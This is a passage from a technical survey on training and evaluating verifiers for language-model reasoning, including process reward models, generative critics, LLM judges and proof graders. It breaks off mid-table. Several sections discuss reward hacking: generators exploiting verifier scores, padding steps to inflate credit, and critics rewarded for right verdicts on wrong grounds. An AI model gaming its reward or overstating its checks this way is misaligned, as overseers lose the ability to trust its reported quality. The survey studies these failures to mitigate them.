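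$$\left|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)\right| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $N$ the number of solutions and $|\mathcal{R}|$ the number of reward functions under consideration. The error grows only polynomially with length, so learning from totals is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, apart from factors of that kind.

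When many solutions pass through the same intermediate state, wrong step rewards can't cancel out in every solution and go unnoticed. The data then combine different beginnings with different endings, so dividing the reward wrongly between the two makes some of the totals wrong.

The result depends on a measure of coverage, $C$, which compares how often $\pi$ reaches a given state and takes a given step there with how often the model that produced the data does the same. $C$ is the largest such ratio over all states and steps. Suppose a solution has 20 steps with two options each, the data contain both options equally often, and $\pi$ always takes the same one. If only the latest choice affects what follows, each combination of state and option makes up a quarter of the data, so $C$ is 4. If the state includes every earlier choice, about one solution in a million matches what $\pi$ does,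 so $C$ is about a million.

Language models fall into the second case, because each new token depends on all the text before it. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, when discussing a related method, that at the token level their coverage measure essentially becomes coverage of whole solutions. Their bound still holds in that case but guarantees very little.

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, gets the opposite result by dropping the assumption of good coverage. In this model, each later step blurs the difference between a good and a bad earlier one, so the information that the final result carries about step $t$ shrinks like $\eta^{H-t}$, with $\eta$ below 1. In simplified form, the final result can be used to judge only about the last

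$$H_{\text{crit}} \approx \frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

steps, where $n$ is the number of samples and $\Delta^2$ the strength of the signal. Judging earlier steps takes exponentially more data. Emadi's example is a factory line with 10,000 test items and $\Delta^2$ = 0.2. With $\eta$ = 0.85 the limit is 47 steps, and ten times as many items would add only 14.

Sampling more solutions from the same starting point doesn't help much either, because their results are correlated. With a correlation of 0.2, any number of samples gives no more information than five independent ones. Checking some of the intermediate steps helps because each check restores the signal. If every step degrades the signal equally, evenly spaced checks work best, but the number of checks still has to grow almost in proportion to the length of the solution.

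Guo (2026), in the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, finds that supervising the steps gives a much smaller advantage, of order $T/\log T$ for a chain of length $T$. This advantage depends on a condition called chain non-redundancy. The gap is polynomial in length, so it doesn't contradict Jia and colleagues, who allow for polynomial factors. The exponential gap does conflict with their conclusion. Emadi attributes the conflict to coverage, which gets exponentially worse with length in the new setting.

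None of this theory covers false positives, which are solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. Jia and colleagues assume that the final result is the sum of the step rewards, and Emadi assumes that a solution succeeds only if every step is correct. If the step rewards are supposed to measure soundness, neither assumption holds on olympiad problems, where flawed reasoning often reaches the right answer. In that case, even with unlimited final-answer data and perfect coverage, the label alone could not distinguish a sound solution from a false positive.

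### Why DeepSeek-R1 left step rewards out

Using a verifier as a training reward is riskier than using it for selection. Best-of-n selection returns an overrated solution only if the generator writes one. Training makes high-scoring solutions more common, so a rare kind of flawed solution that the verifier overrates can become typical of the generator's output. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises but the quality it is supposed to measure does not.

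DeepSeek trained R1 using checks of the final answer and left step-trained verifiers out of large-scale training. Cui and colleagues describe the obstacles to using these verifiers and report that DeepSeek reached similar conclusions. Solutions don't divide naturally into steps, and a wrong step can be useful if it rules out an approach. Developers also have to retrain the verifier as the generator changes, which requires new step labels each time. Training the verifier separately adds to the cost.

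These objections concerned the methods available in early 2025. PRIME needs no new step labels, and progress rewards give credit to a wrong step if it helps. The risk of exploitation is harder to remove. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* explains that methods which add up imperfect step rewards also add up their errors, so a generator can increase its total reward with steps that score higher than they should.

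Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, trained a model with a reward that combined a step-trained verifier's scores into one number per solution. The scores kept rising while the share of correct answers stayed flat. The verifier they examined was fairly well calibrated on MATH-500 but much less so on harder problems, where it gave low scores to many correct solutions. Zhang, Shan and colleagues found that rewards from several existing verifiers rose while accuracy fell. Their conditional rewards were less prone to this problem and performed about as well as checking answers directly.

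### Letting the answer check go first

VeriGate rewards solutions for correct final answers and uses step scores only when the answer check provides no training signal. It builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method that samples a group of solutions to each problem and rewards each one by how far it scores above the group average. If every solution in the group is wrong, none scores above the average and the generator learns nothing from the reward. With eight samples, each with a 5% chance of being right, this happens 66% of the time. For a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, Agrawal and colleagues found no right answer in the group on 41.7% of MATH problems before training and on 39.3% after one pass through the data.

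The rule has three cases:

- If the group contains both right and wrong answers, train on the answer check alone.
- If all the answers are wrong, train on the step scores.
- If all the answers are right, leave the step scores out, because the generator can already solve the problem.

When step scores are in use, the credit for step $j$ of solution $i$ is the sum of the scores $r_{i,k}$ from that step to the end. VeriGate then subtracts the group average $\bar c$ and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma(c)$:

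$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k}, \qquad A_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j} - \bar c}{\sigma(c)},$$

where $S_i$ is the number of steps in the solution. If some change in style raises all the credits for a problem by the same amount, or multiplies them by the same factor, $A_{i,j}$ stays the same and the generator gains nothing from it. Padding is a different matter. Ten empty steps with scores of 0.97 add 9.7 to the credit of every step before them, and the proof gives no protection against that.

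Agrawal and colleagues report that VeriGate raised average accuracy on six benchmarks by about 20% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for a seven-billion-parameter one. They also report less reward hacking and better reasoning than with answer checks alone. But the rule never uses step scores to lower the reward for a right answer. In a mixed group, it gives candidates D and E the same reward, and in a group of right answers it penalises neither. Any improvement in soundness must come indirectly, from what the generator learns on problems it fails completely.

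### Does answer-only training improve the reasoning?

Step labels would matter much less in training if rewards for right answers already made models reason soundly. The gains from those rewards can disappear when a model has many attempts, which is one reason to doubt that they do. Setlur and colleagues found that a generator trained on final-answer rewards did worse on pass@n with 64 or more samples than a version with no reinforcement learning. The trained generator wrote less varied solutions, so it seems to have become more reliable on problems it could already solve but less able to solve others. Progress rewards did not have this effect.

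The reply is that pass@n counts lucky guesses, and every extra sample gives an untrained model another chance to make one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, the 2025 paper that found more rigorous reasoning after such training, uses a stricter measure, CoT-pass@k, which counts a problem as solved only if at least one of $k$ samples has both a right answer and correct reasoning. For the five duck candidates, pass@2 is 0.7 but CoT-pass@2 is 0.4, because only candidate D reaches the right answer through correct reasoning. By this measure, the models trained on final-answer rewards kept their lead.

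Simple arithmetic shows how a reward that ignores reasoning could still improve it. Let $s$ be the share of sound solutions, all of which reach the right answer, and $g$ the share of the others that get there anyway. Sound solutions then beat the average reward by

$$1 - \left[s + (1-s)g\right] = (1-s)(1-g).$$

This is about 0.41 for the GSM8K generator of Uesato and colleagues, and about 0.20 for the competition problems that students graded in Guo and colleagues' study. Training favours sound reasoning in both cases, but about half as much in the second, where flawed reasoning often reaches the right answer.

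False positives, which reach the right answer through unsound reasoning, don't necessarily become rarer among the right answers, because they get the same reward as sound solutions. If training adjusted each solution separately, both would become more likely by the same factor, and wrong answers less likely. The share of false positives can fall only if training strengthens general habits, such as checking each case, that succeed on more problems than guessing does. The dispute is about how far such habits carry over to other problems, which can't be determined from the reward formula.

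The small language model that judged the reasoning for CoT-pass@k may have missed subtle gaps and so overstated how much of it is sound. The expert grades from Guo and colleagues' study are more reliable, and they show that models trained with final-answer rewards still produced many false positives. But the experts did not grade solutions from the same models before reinforcement learning, so their results can't show whether the training made the problem better or worse.

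## Language models as judges of reasoning

A language model can detect the error in candidate E's solution to the duck problem, where 16 − 7 is given as 8. Developers can use such judgments to choose better training examples for an ordinary verifier, or use the judging model as the verifier. Both uses have improved answer selection. But developers still train most of these judges on final-answer labels, and a judge may miss mistakes that it would make itself.

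### Choosing training examples in a knockout

Kawabata and Sugawara had shown on yes/no questions that a verifier gets better at picking sound reasoning when GPT-4 chooses its positive examples. Their method REPS (Rationale Enhancement through Pairwise Selection) does without GPT-4 and lets the generator, Llama-2 7B, judge its own work. For each training question, it works as follows:

1. Sample solutions, discard those with a wrong final answer, and keep eight of the rest.
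2. Arrange the eight in pairs. Show the model the question, the right answer and two rationales, and ask which rationale is more factual and consistent. The model writes a justification and then names its choice.
3. Repeat each comparison five times, alternating the order of the two rationales, because language models tend to favour one position. The rationale with more votes goes through.
4. Play two more rounds, until one rationale is left. It becomes a positive training example. The negative examples are solutions with wrong answers, as usual.

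This takes seven matches, or 35 comparisons, per question. The finished verifier takes no more compute to run than any other, because the researchers use the judge only to build the training set.

The researchers measured the verifier's rationale accuracy and task performance. Rationale accuracy is again how often it picks the one candidate in five that has both valid reasoning and the right answer. Task performance is the share of questions for which it picks a correct answer from five ordinary samples.

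| Dataset | Rationale accuracy, ordinary labels | Rationale accuracy, REPS | Task performance, ordinary labels | Task performance, REPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 38.9% | 53.1% | 52.4% | 54.8% |
| DROP | 36.0% | 40.9% | 45.8% | 46.9% |
| StrategyQA | 30.1% | 39.0% | 67.1% | 67.3% |

The REPS verifier was clearly better than the other verifier at finding sound reasoning, but only slightly better at finding right answers. The researchers compared the two verifiers' choices by hand on 100 pairs per dataset and preferred the REPS verifier's in 63 pairs from ARC-Challenge, 60 from DROP and 61 from StrategyQA. Any one of these counts could be partly luck, but a total of 184 out of 300 is very unlikely to be due to chance alone.

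The knockout always produces a winner, even if all eight rationales are bad. Only 19% of Llama-2's right answers on StrategyQA had valid reasoning. If that share were the same for every question, all eight rationales for a question would be flawed 19% of the time (0.81 to the eighth power). The real figure must be higher, because flawed rationales cluster on the harder questions. A judge that could reject all eight would avoid these bad examples, as GPT-4 did in the earlier experiment.

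### Comparing in pairs or scoring one at a time

The obvious alternative to a knockout is to ask the model for a score from 1 to 5 for each rationale. Kawabata and Sugawara tried this with an existing method, G-Eval, which weights each possible score by the probability the model gives it:

$$g(s) = \sum_{t=1}^{5} t \; p(t \mid s).$$

They scored each of the eight rationales five times and kept the one with the highest average, so the number of judgments (40) was close to the 35 in the knockout. Verifiers trained on the chosen rationales had these rationale accuracies:

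| Dataset | Ordinary labels | Direct scoring | Knockout |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 38.9% | 45.0% | 53.1% |
| DROP | 36.0% | 40.7% | 40.9% |
| StrategyQA | 30.1% | 30.4% | 39.0% |

Direct scoring matched the knockout on DROP but was useless on StrategyQA. A small model may give nearly every plausible rationale the same score, while comparing two rationales forces it to look for a difference. However, some of the knockout's advantage may come from having the model write a justification before it chooses, whereas G-Eval reads the score off the token probabilities.

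### How more comparisons made the results worse

Rationale accuracy fell when Kawabata and Sugawara raised the number of candidates from 4 to 64, and also when they raised the number of votes from 3 to 20. More candidates should have given a better winner, and more votes should have made each match more reliable. The chosen rationales also grew longer in both cases. The model seems slightly biased toward long text, and repeated comparison strengthens that bias.

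A rough calculation shows how this can happen. If the judge votes for the longer of two equally good rationales 55% of the time, the longer one wins a match 59% of the time with five independent votes and 67% of the time with 19. The longest of eight rationales then wins a knockout with five votes per match 21% of the time, less than twice the 12.5% expected by chance. The longest of 64 wins a knockout with 19 votes per match 9% of the time, nearly six times the 1.6% expected by chance.

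Voting averages out random errors, but it makes a consistent bias more likely to decide the result. Best-of-n selection has the same weakness, because a larger pool of candidates is more likely to include one that the verifier overrates. Kawabata and Sugawara suggest tuning the number of candidates and votes on held-out questions, which limits the effect of the bias but doesn't remove it.

### Verifiers that write a critique

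An ordinary verifier gives its score without writing anything, so it has to detect every mistake in a single pass. A generative verifier first writes a critique, as a generator writes a rationale before its answer. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained such a model, GenRM, using next-token prediction, the same objective used to train language models. Each training example consists of a problem, a solution, a critique, the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and the word "Yes" or "No".

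At test time, the score is the probability of "Yes". Because two critiques of one solution can disagree, GenRM writes $K$ of them and averages:

$$r(x, y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p\left(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, c_k\right),$$

where $x$ is the problem, $y$ the solution and $c_k$ the $k$-th critique. The researchers used 32 critiques unless they stated otherwise.

In one example from the GenRM paper, a word problem involves two streaming services that cost $10 a month each, with 20% off for buying both. The solution applies the discount to only one service and gets $8 instead of $16. An ordinary verifier scored this solution 0.999. GenRM recalculated the price of the bundle, detected the difference and scored the solution 0.0015.

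The training critiques came from Gemini 1.0 Pro, which had also written the solutions. The simplest way to filter the critiques is to keep those whose verdict is right, but this also keeps lucky guesses, since a guess is right half the time. If the model finds the real mistake in 40% of wrong solutions and guesses on the rest, the filter keeps 70% of its critiques of those solutions, and three in seven of the ones it keeps are lucky guesses. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues therefore also showed Gemini a reference solution that reached the right answer, which made real mistakes easier to find. They left the reference out of the verifier's training text, so the verifier had to learn to judge solutions without one. Generating the critiques this way improved the verifier considerably.

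With a nine-billion-parameter GenRM, best-of-n selection raised Gemini's accuracy on GSM8K from 73% to 93.4%. The same verifier, trained only on school problems, also helped with harder mathematics from a broad multiple-choice test, MMLU:

| Subject | One sample | Ordinary verifier | GenRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
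| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

Most of the gain comes from having a verifier. Critiques add another 0.5 to 3.5 points and help more on the harder subjects. A version of GenRM that answered "Yes" or "No" directly, without critiques, was about as good as the ordinary verifier or slightly better.

On MATH, GenRM needed about five candidate solutions to match the ordinary verifier's result with 32, which is 6.4 times fewer. But at 32 critiques per candidate, GenRM has to write about 160 critiques, while the ordinary verifier runs once on each of its 32 candidates. GenRM may therefore not save computation, even though it needs fewer solutions.

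### Critics that check each step

GenRM gives one verdict per solution. Later critics judge individual steps, and they differ mainly in where the right verdicts come from.

She, Liu and colleagues (2025) built the training data for *R-PRM* from the human labels in PRM800K. They had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write four critiques of each labelled step and kept the roughly 289,000 that agreed with the human grader. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on these critiques, then trained it on 269,000 pairs to prefer the critique with the right verdict to the one with the wrong verdict. At test time, the model writes ten critiques per step and averages their verdicts.

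R-PRM provides a fairly direct test of whether writing critiques helps, because the PRM800K verifier in the Qwen comparison learned from the same human labels without them. That verifier had an F1 of 56.5 on ProcessBench, while R-PRM had 65.2 after fine-tuning and 70.4 after the preference training. R-PRM overtook the other verifier with 64,000 training critiques, about a quarter as many examples as that verifier used. Some of the gain must come from the larger model that wrote the critiques.

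Preference training made R-PRM better at finding errors but also more likely to reject correct solutions. On OlympiadBench, it raised the share of flawed solutions in which R-PRM found the error from 48.6% to 60.2%, but lowered the share of correct solutions that R-PRM accepted from 77.3% to 67.8%. The verifier without critiques accepted 87.3% of correct solutions. In best-of-8 selection, R-PRM averaged 49.6% over six benchmarks, compared with 48.0% for majority voting. About half of that lead comes from two questions on a 40-question contest.

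*Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) reports that its critic, ThinkPRM, outperforms ordinary step-trained verifiers while using as few as 8,000 step labels, far fewer than they use. In *GenPRM* (2025), the critic also writes code to check a step, runs it, and reads the result before giving a verdict. Running code helps with calculations, which language models sometimes get wrong even when their critique is otherwise sensible.

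*StepWiser* first teaches the generator to divide its own solution into coherent chunks, then labels each chunk by comparing the results of sampled continuations that start before and after it. Reinforcement learning rewards the critic when the verdict at the end of its critique matches the label. These labels share the weakness of other continuation labels, so the critic can be rewarded for approving a wrong step that the generator usually repairs, even though its critique may read like a check of soundness.

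### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

All these methods choose or reward critiques by whether their verdicts are correct. A critic can therefore get credit for rejecting a wrong solution even if it faults a correct step. Human step labels make this less likely because the verdict has to be right about a particular step, but the stated reason can still be wrong.

False positives create a worse problem when the verdict concerns the final answer. Suppose GenRM's training data include candidate E, which reaches 18 through two errors that cancel out. The filter discards a critique that spots the error 16 − 7 = 8 and concludes "No", because that verdict disagrees with the answer key, but it keeps a critique that overlooks both errors and concludes "Yes". On such solutions, training therefore favours critiques that miss the errors a judge of reasoning should catch.

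The question the critic has to answer therefore matters. If it is allowed to say that a step is wrong but the final answer is right, it can describe candidate E accurately without penalty.

### Outcome rewards that improved step checking

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* uses this format in its method, TIPS. The critic marks the steps and separately predicts whether the final answer is right. Training rewards only the prediction, so any improvement in the step marks is a side effect.

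The researchers trained two four-billion-parameter Qwen models on only 3,200 solutions to MATH problems and used the human labels in ProcessBench to measure how well the models checked steps. F1 rose from 63.8 to 77.7 for the first model and from 60.3 to 85.2 for the second, which writes longer reasoning. The table compares the better TIPS model with the other critics, taking the ThinkPRM and GenPRM scores from the TIPS paper.

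| Verifier | Parameters | Source of the labels | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K verifier, no critique | 7 billion | Human graders | 56.5 |
| ThinkPRM | 14 billion | Human graders and a larger model | 59.1 |
| R-PRM | 7 billion | Human graders and a larger model | 70.4 |
| GenPRM | 32 billion | Continuations and a larger model | 77.6 |
| TIPS | 4 billion | Final answers | 85.2 |
| o1-mini, prompted without further training | not public | None | 87.9 |

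The rows report results for different starting models, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. A fairer comparison uses only the Qwen model whose score rose from 63.8 to 77.7. Training that same model on implicit rewards, with 197,000 solutions and their final-answer labels, gave a score of 41.5. Training it on corrected continuation labels gave 61.7.

Two further checks support the claim that the critic learned to verify. When the researchers had the model output labels without any reasoning, the same training raised F1 by only 0.7 points, so the improvement depends on the written critique. They also trained the same model to solve problems instead of judging them. It improved slightly on one competition, the AIME, but its ProcessBench score fell to 62.8. The TIPS version did no better on the AIME than before training, so better problem-solving does not explain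 its gain.

An inequality in the paper explains when this side effect should appear. Let $Z$ be the critique, $Y$ the true correctness of the steps, $D$ whether the final answer is right, and $R$ what the model has worked out before it starts writing. If the critic's final prediction is wrong with probability $P_e$, then

$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \;\geq\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R).$$

The left side is the information the critique carries about the steps. $H$ measures uncertainty in bits, and $H_b$ does the same for a yes/no event with the given probability. The critique must contain information about the steps if the verdict is hard to guess in advance, the critic usually gets it right, and correct steps nearly determine whether the answer is right.

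That last condition is a known weak point. Suppose 40% of solutions are sound, the critic is wrong 10% of the time, and it has no information about the outcome before it starts writing. If 14% of flawed solutions reach the right answer, roughly as on GSM8K, the right side of the inequality is about 1.00 − 0.47 − 0.35 = 0.18 bits. If 67% do, as in Guo and colleagues' competition problems, it is about 0.72 − 0.47 − 0.55 = −0.30 bits. A negative bound guarantees nothing, so the theory gives no reason to expect outcome rewards to help, though they still may.

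The better TIPS model scored 80.0 on ProcessBench's Omni-MATH problems. This implies that it catches some false positives, though not exactly how many. Of the 759 flawed solutions to these problems, 259 are false positives, meaning that their final answer is correct. A critic that missed all 259 could score at most 79.4, even if it judged every other solution correctly. If the TIPS model accepts 85% of the correct solutions, its score means that it finds the error in more than 70 of the 259.

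Two annotators with doctorate-level training also read critiques that the weaker TIPS model wrote of 60 ProcessBench solutions. The model located the first error in 47 solutions, explaining 38 of those errors accurately and misdescribing the other nine, about a fifth. The annotators did not grade critiques from before the training, so the result doesn't show whether training improved the explanations.

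In one experiment, the critic was an older seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. Rewarding it for right verdicts quickly made it better at predicting whether the final answer was right, but its step checking peaked early and then got worse. It had apparently found a way to tell that a solution was wrong without working out where. A version of the same model that had first learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did not get worse. The method seems to strengthen an existing habit of checking steps, and it works less well if that habit is weak.

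Gains were also smaller for agents that use tools, where the critic found the first wrong action 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points more often. An agent can fail because it never took a necessary action, and then there may be no wrong action to find.

The stronger TIPS model got better at finding errors, but this hardly improved its ability to pick correct solutions. When choosing among eight solutions, it averaged 73.3% accuracy across five benchmarks, up from 72.8% before the training. Majority voting averaged 67.8%.

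### General-purpose judges and what they cost

In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) get better judgments from existing models without training them. An ordinary model judge outputs only its most probable score, which left 27% of comparisons tied on Terminal-Bench, a set of long command-line tasks. They instead average the scores on a 20-point scale, weighting each by its probability, much as G-Eval does. They also show the judge two candidates at once, repeat each evaluation, and ask separately about the task's requirements, the output and signs of errors.

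In one task, an agent had to speed up a database query without changing its output. One attempt waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the two outputs. The other compared its new query's output with results from an altered copy of the database, so its check proved little, and its query failed the hidden test. Over 100 evaluations, a judge using a five-point scale scored the good attempt higher 12 times and gave both the same score 88 times. With averaged scores on the 20-point scale, the judge scored the good attempt higher 77 times and the bad one higher 23 times.

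Using Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose among five attempts by GPT-5.5 raised the success rate on Terminal-Bench from 83.1% to 86.5%. A perfect selector would have reached 92.1%, so the judge achieved a little over a third of the possible gain. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, it achieved a quarter of the possible gain, raising the rate from 76.1% to 78.2% when a perfect selector would have reached 84.4%. In competition mathematics, where the measure is again the final answer, scoring candidates separately gave 83.3% on the AIME, an earlier pairwise method gave 86.0%, and the new method gave 90.0%. Comparing in pairs therefore again did better than separate scoring, this time with much stronger models, although separate scoring also used fewer judgments.

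The method requires many judgments. Eight repeats of three questions make 24 evaluations per comparison, so comparing all ten pairs among five candidates takes 240. Kwok and colleagues reduce the number by comparing each candidate only with a few front-runners. In a test with 20 candidates per task, using three front-runners gave 66.2% accuracy with 4,723 comparisons in total, while comparing every pair gave 67.4% with 13,111.

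*AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) makes the judge an agent that plans, checks the solution in several rounds, and can run Python code. A forward pass checks whether each step follows from the one before. A backward pass starts from the answer and checks whether it meets all the conditions in the problem. In the duck problem, the backward pass should catch candidate A, which leaves out the muffins.

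They trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on 15,000 examples, keeping only checks that ended in the right verdict, and then on 50,000 more with a reward for right verdicts. Here are its results with 128 candidates per problem:

| Verifier | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentV-RL, 4 billion parameters | 79.0% | 93.3% | 53.3% |
| Same Qwen model, untrained | 72.4% | 92.2% | 36.7% |
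| Qwen's step-trained verifier, 7 billion | 70.2% | 95.4% | 46.7% |
| Best answer-level reward model, 70 billion | 55.4% | 91.5% | 40.0% |

The paper's headline result is that AgentV-RL beats answer-level reward models by 25.2 points on MATH-500, but this figure comes from a comparison with one model, which scored 53.8%. AgentV-RL leads the best answer-level reward model in the same table by 23.6 points and the untrained Qwen model by 6.6. On GSM8K, the step-trained verifier did better than AgentV-RL and uses much less compute.

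One full check takes an average of 8,349 tokens and 323 seconds, compared with 2,560 tokens and 119 seconds for the untrained model. Checking 128 candidates for a single problem therefore takes over a million tokens. Using only the forward or the backward pass halves the computation but loses some accuracy. So much computation makes sense for a hard problem where one good answer is valuable, but it is hard to justify for school arithmetic.

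### When the judge and the generator are the same model

If a model has wrongly learned that Supreme Court justices serve nine-month terms, it will write rationales that say so, and it will probably approve them when it acts as the judge. REPS is open to this problem because Llama-2 7B both wrote the rationales and picked the winners. GenRM is less directly exposed because its judge was a separate model, but Gemini wrote both the solutions and the critiques used to train that judge.

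Taking a majority vote over repeated judgments doesn't correct mistakes the judge makes every time. Suppose a judge always accepts 10% of flawed solutions, because it shares the misconception behind them, and has a 20% chance of accepting each of the others on any one vote. It would accept 28% of flawed solutions with one vote and 12% with a majority of nine, but no number of votes would bring the figure below 10%. Kwok and colleagues also saw diminishing returns from repetition, which they attribute to correlated biases on harder examples. Their pairwise accuracy rose from 74.7% with one evaluation to 77.5% with 16.

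Iyengar's eight judges made overlapping errors, so using a different model as judge doesn't guarantee different mistakes. None of the experiments on REPS, GenRM or LLM-as-a-Verifier isolates the effect of using the same model as generator and judge, so the size of the extra risk from doing so is unknown.

Still, a model can judge its own work to some extent. Rationales picked by Llama-2 made a better verifier, and people agreed with that verifier's choices more often than not. Llama-2 samples both sound and unsound rationales for the same question, and it can sometimes recognise the better one when comparing them. This works for careless mistakes, which vary from sample to sample, but it can't work for a misconception that appears in every sample.

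Information that the generator did not have can expose some of these mistakes. REPS shows the judge the right answer, GenRM's training critiques drew on a reference solution, and GenPRM and AgentV-RL run code. Each method catches only certain errors. For example, running Python can catch the error in 16 − 7 = 8, but not a false claim about how long a Supreme Court justice serves.

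## Proof grading and machine-checked steps

A proof has no final answer that a program can compare with a key. If the task is to prove that $a + b \geq 2\sqrt{ab}$ for all positive $a$ and $b$, every attempt ends with the inequality given in the question. Final-answer labels and sampled continuations therefore don't help, and high scores on answer-only contests don't reliably predict how well a model writes proofs. Developers instead use grades for the whole argument or software that checks its logic.

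### Scoring proofs against a rubric

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier to grade proofs and then used its grades to train a generator. They collected 17,503 problems from olympiads and similar contests and had an earlier DeepSeek model write and revise proofs. Mathematical experts scored a random sample of these proofs on three levels:

- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof with every step justified.
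- 0.5 for a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or omitted details.
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap.

For the inequality above, a correct expansion of $(\sqrt{a} - \sqrt{b})^2 \geq 0$ earns 1. The same proof with a harmless slip in one line might earn 0.5, and a solution that only checks a few pairs of numbers earns 0. The rubric also requires a solution that relies on a result from a paper to prove that result.

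The verifier reads the problem and the proof, without a reference solution. It lists any faults and then gives a score $s'$. If the experts gave the proof a score of $s$, the verifier's reward is

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}}, \qquad R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|,$$

where $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the response contains both parts in the required form and 0 otherwise. For a proof worth 0, a score of 0.5 earns half the reward and a score of 1 earns nothing.

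This reward has the same loophole as selecting critiques by verdict alone. A verifier could give a score of 0 to the solution that tries a few pairs of numbers, citing a division by zero that never happens, and still get the full reward.

### A second model to check the faults

Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with a meta-verifier, a model that grades the verifier's analysis. Experts scored a set of analyses by whether the faults were real and whether they justified the score, and the researchers trained the meta-verifier on those judgments. The verifier's reward then became

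$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}},$$

where $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the meta-verifier's grade. Because the terms multiply, an analysis with a grade of 0 earns nothing even if its score for the proof is exactly right.

On held-out proofs, the meta-verifier's average grade for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's proof scores stayed as accurate as before. Because training had rewarded the verifier for getting high grades from the meta-verifier, some of the rise may reflect biases in the meta-verifier's grading rather than better analyses.

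*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested verifiers against expert annotations of 888 model-written proofs of university-level problems. The experts marked errors throughout each proof and separated fatal errors from those that a small correction would fix, because the first error in a proof is often not the one that invalidates it. A language model compared each verifier's analysis with the expert's. The model's assessments agreed with those of human experts 96.7% of the time.

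GPT-5.5, at its highest effort setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1% for reasons that matched the experts'. About a quarter of its correct rejections were therefore made for wrong or incomplete reasons.

Kong and colleagues also trained a 35-billion-parameter verifier, adding one component at a time. These are its results on 94 held-out proofs, counting only the verdicts:

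| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% |
| Reward for the right verdict | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| Reward for the verdict and the reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% |
| With more expert labels on difficult proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% |
| With repaired proofs as positive examples | 81.4% | 77.0% |
| Accepting only if all eight checks accept | 79.4% | 85.0% |
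| GPT-5.5, without this training | 63.2% | 80.0% |

Rewarding the verifier's reasons also improved its verdicts, unlike in the work of Shao and colleagues. But the gain of about five points comes from only a few proofs, so it could be noise. Adding repaired proofs to the training data made a much bigger difference. Most of the difficult proofs that experts had labelled were flawed, and the verifier had learned to reject proofs too readily. The researchers had models repair flawed proofs by following the experts' corrections, then added about 1,200 of the repaired proofs as examples of valid ones.

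Strong general models can also be too strict. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs in the full benchmark, and in 94 of them it treated something harmless, such as a conventional omission or a choice of notation, as a serious error.

### Labels from repeated checks

As a generator improves, its errors get harder to spot and experts need longer to grade its proofs. Shao and colleagues therefore automated the labelling:

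1. Sample $n$ independent analyses of the proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, run the meta-verifier $m$ times. Keep the analysis if a majority of these checks confirm it.
3. Look at the analyses that give the lowest score. If at least $k$ of them pass the check, label the proof with that score.
4. If no analysis finds a genuine fault, label the proof 1. Discard any remaining proofs or send them to experts.

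Suppose one analysis has a 20% chance of finding a subtle error. The chance that at least one of sixteen independent analyses finds it is then 97%. But if each analysis also has a 5% chance of inventing a fault in a sound proof, the chance that at least one of the sixteen does so is 56%. The meta-verifier is meant to remove these false alarms. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgments.

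Repeated checks of the same proof are not fully independent. Kong and colleagues' verifier accepted 23% of invalid proofs before they required eight acceptances, and 15% afterward. If every invalid proof had a 23% chance of passing each check, almost none would pass all eight. Some flawed proofs evidently pass nearly every time, and an automatic procedure would label them correct.

In *ProofVerifier* (2026), several language models label each proof, and human graders audit the labels where needed. This reduced annotation effort more than twelvefold.

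### Training the generator to grade its own proofs

When Shao and colleagues asked a generator to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded the self-assessment as well as the proof. If the verifier gives the proof a score of $s$ and the generator predicts $s'$, the reward is

$$R = R_{\text{format}}\left[\,0.76\, s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,R_{\text{meta}}\right].$$

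A worthless proof presented as perfect earns 0. The same proof with an accurate account of its faults earns 0.24, and a correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. The generator can earn the most by finding and fixing its mistakes before it finishes. But the verifier supplies $s$, so this reward still encourages flawed proofs that the verifier overrates.

For the hardest problems, the system starts with 64 proofs and writes 64 analyses of each. It then revises the best-scoring proofs to address the faults found, stopping when one proof passes all 64 checks or after 16 rounds.

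### Which results experts graded

Experts graded the contest results, but the system's own verifier graded some of the others:

| Test | Grader | Result |
|---|---|---|
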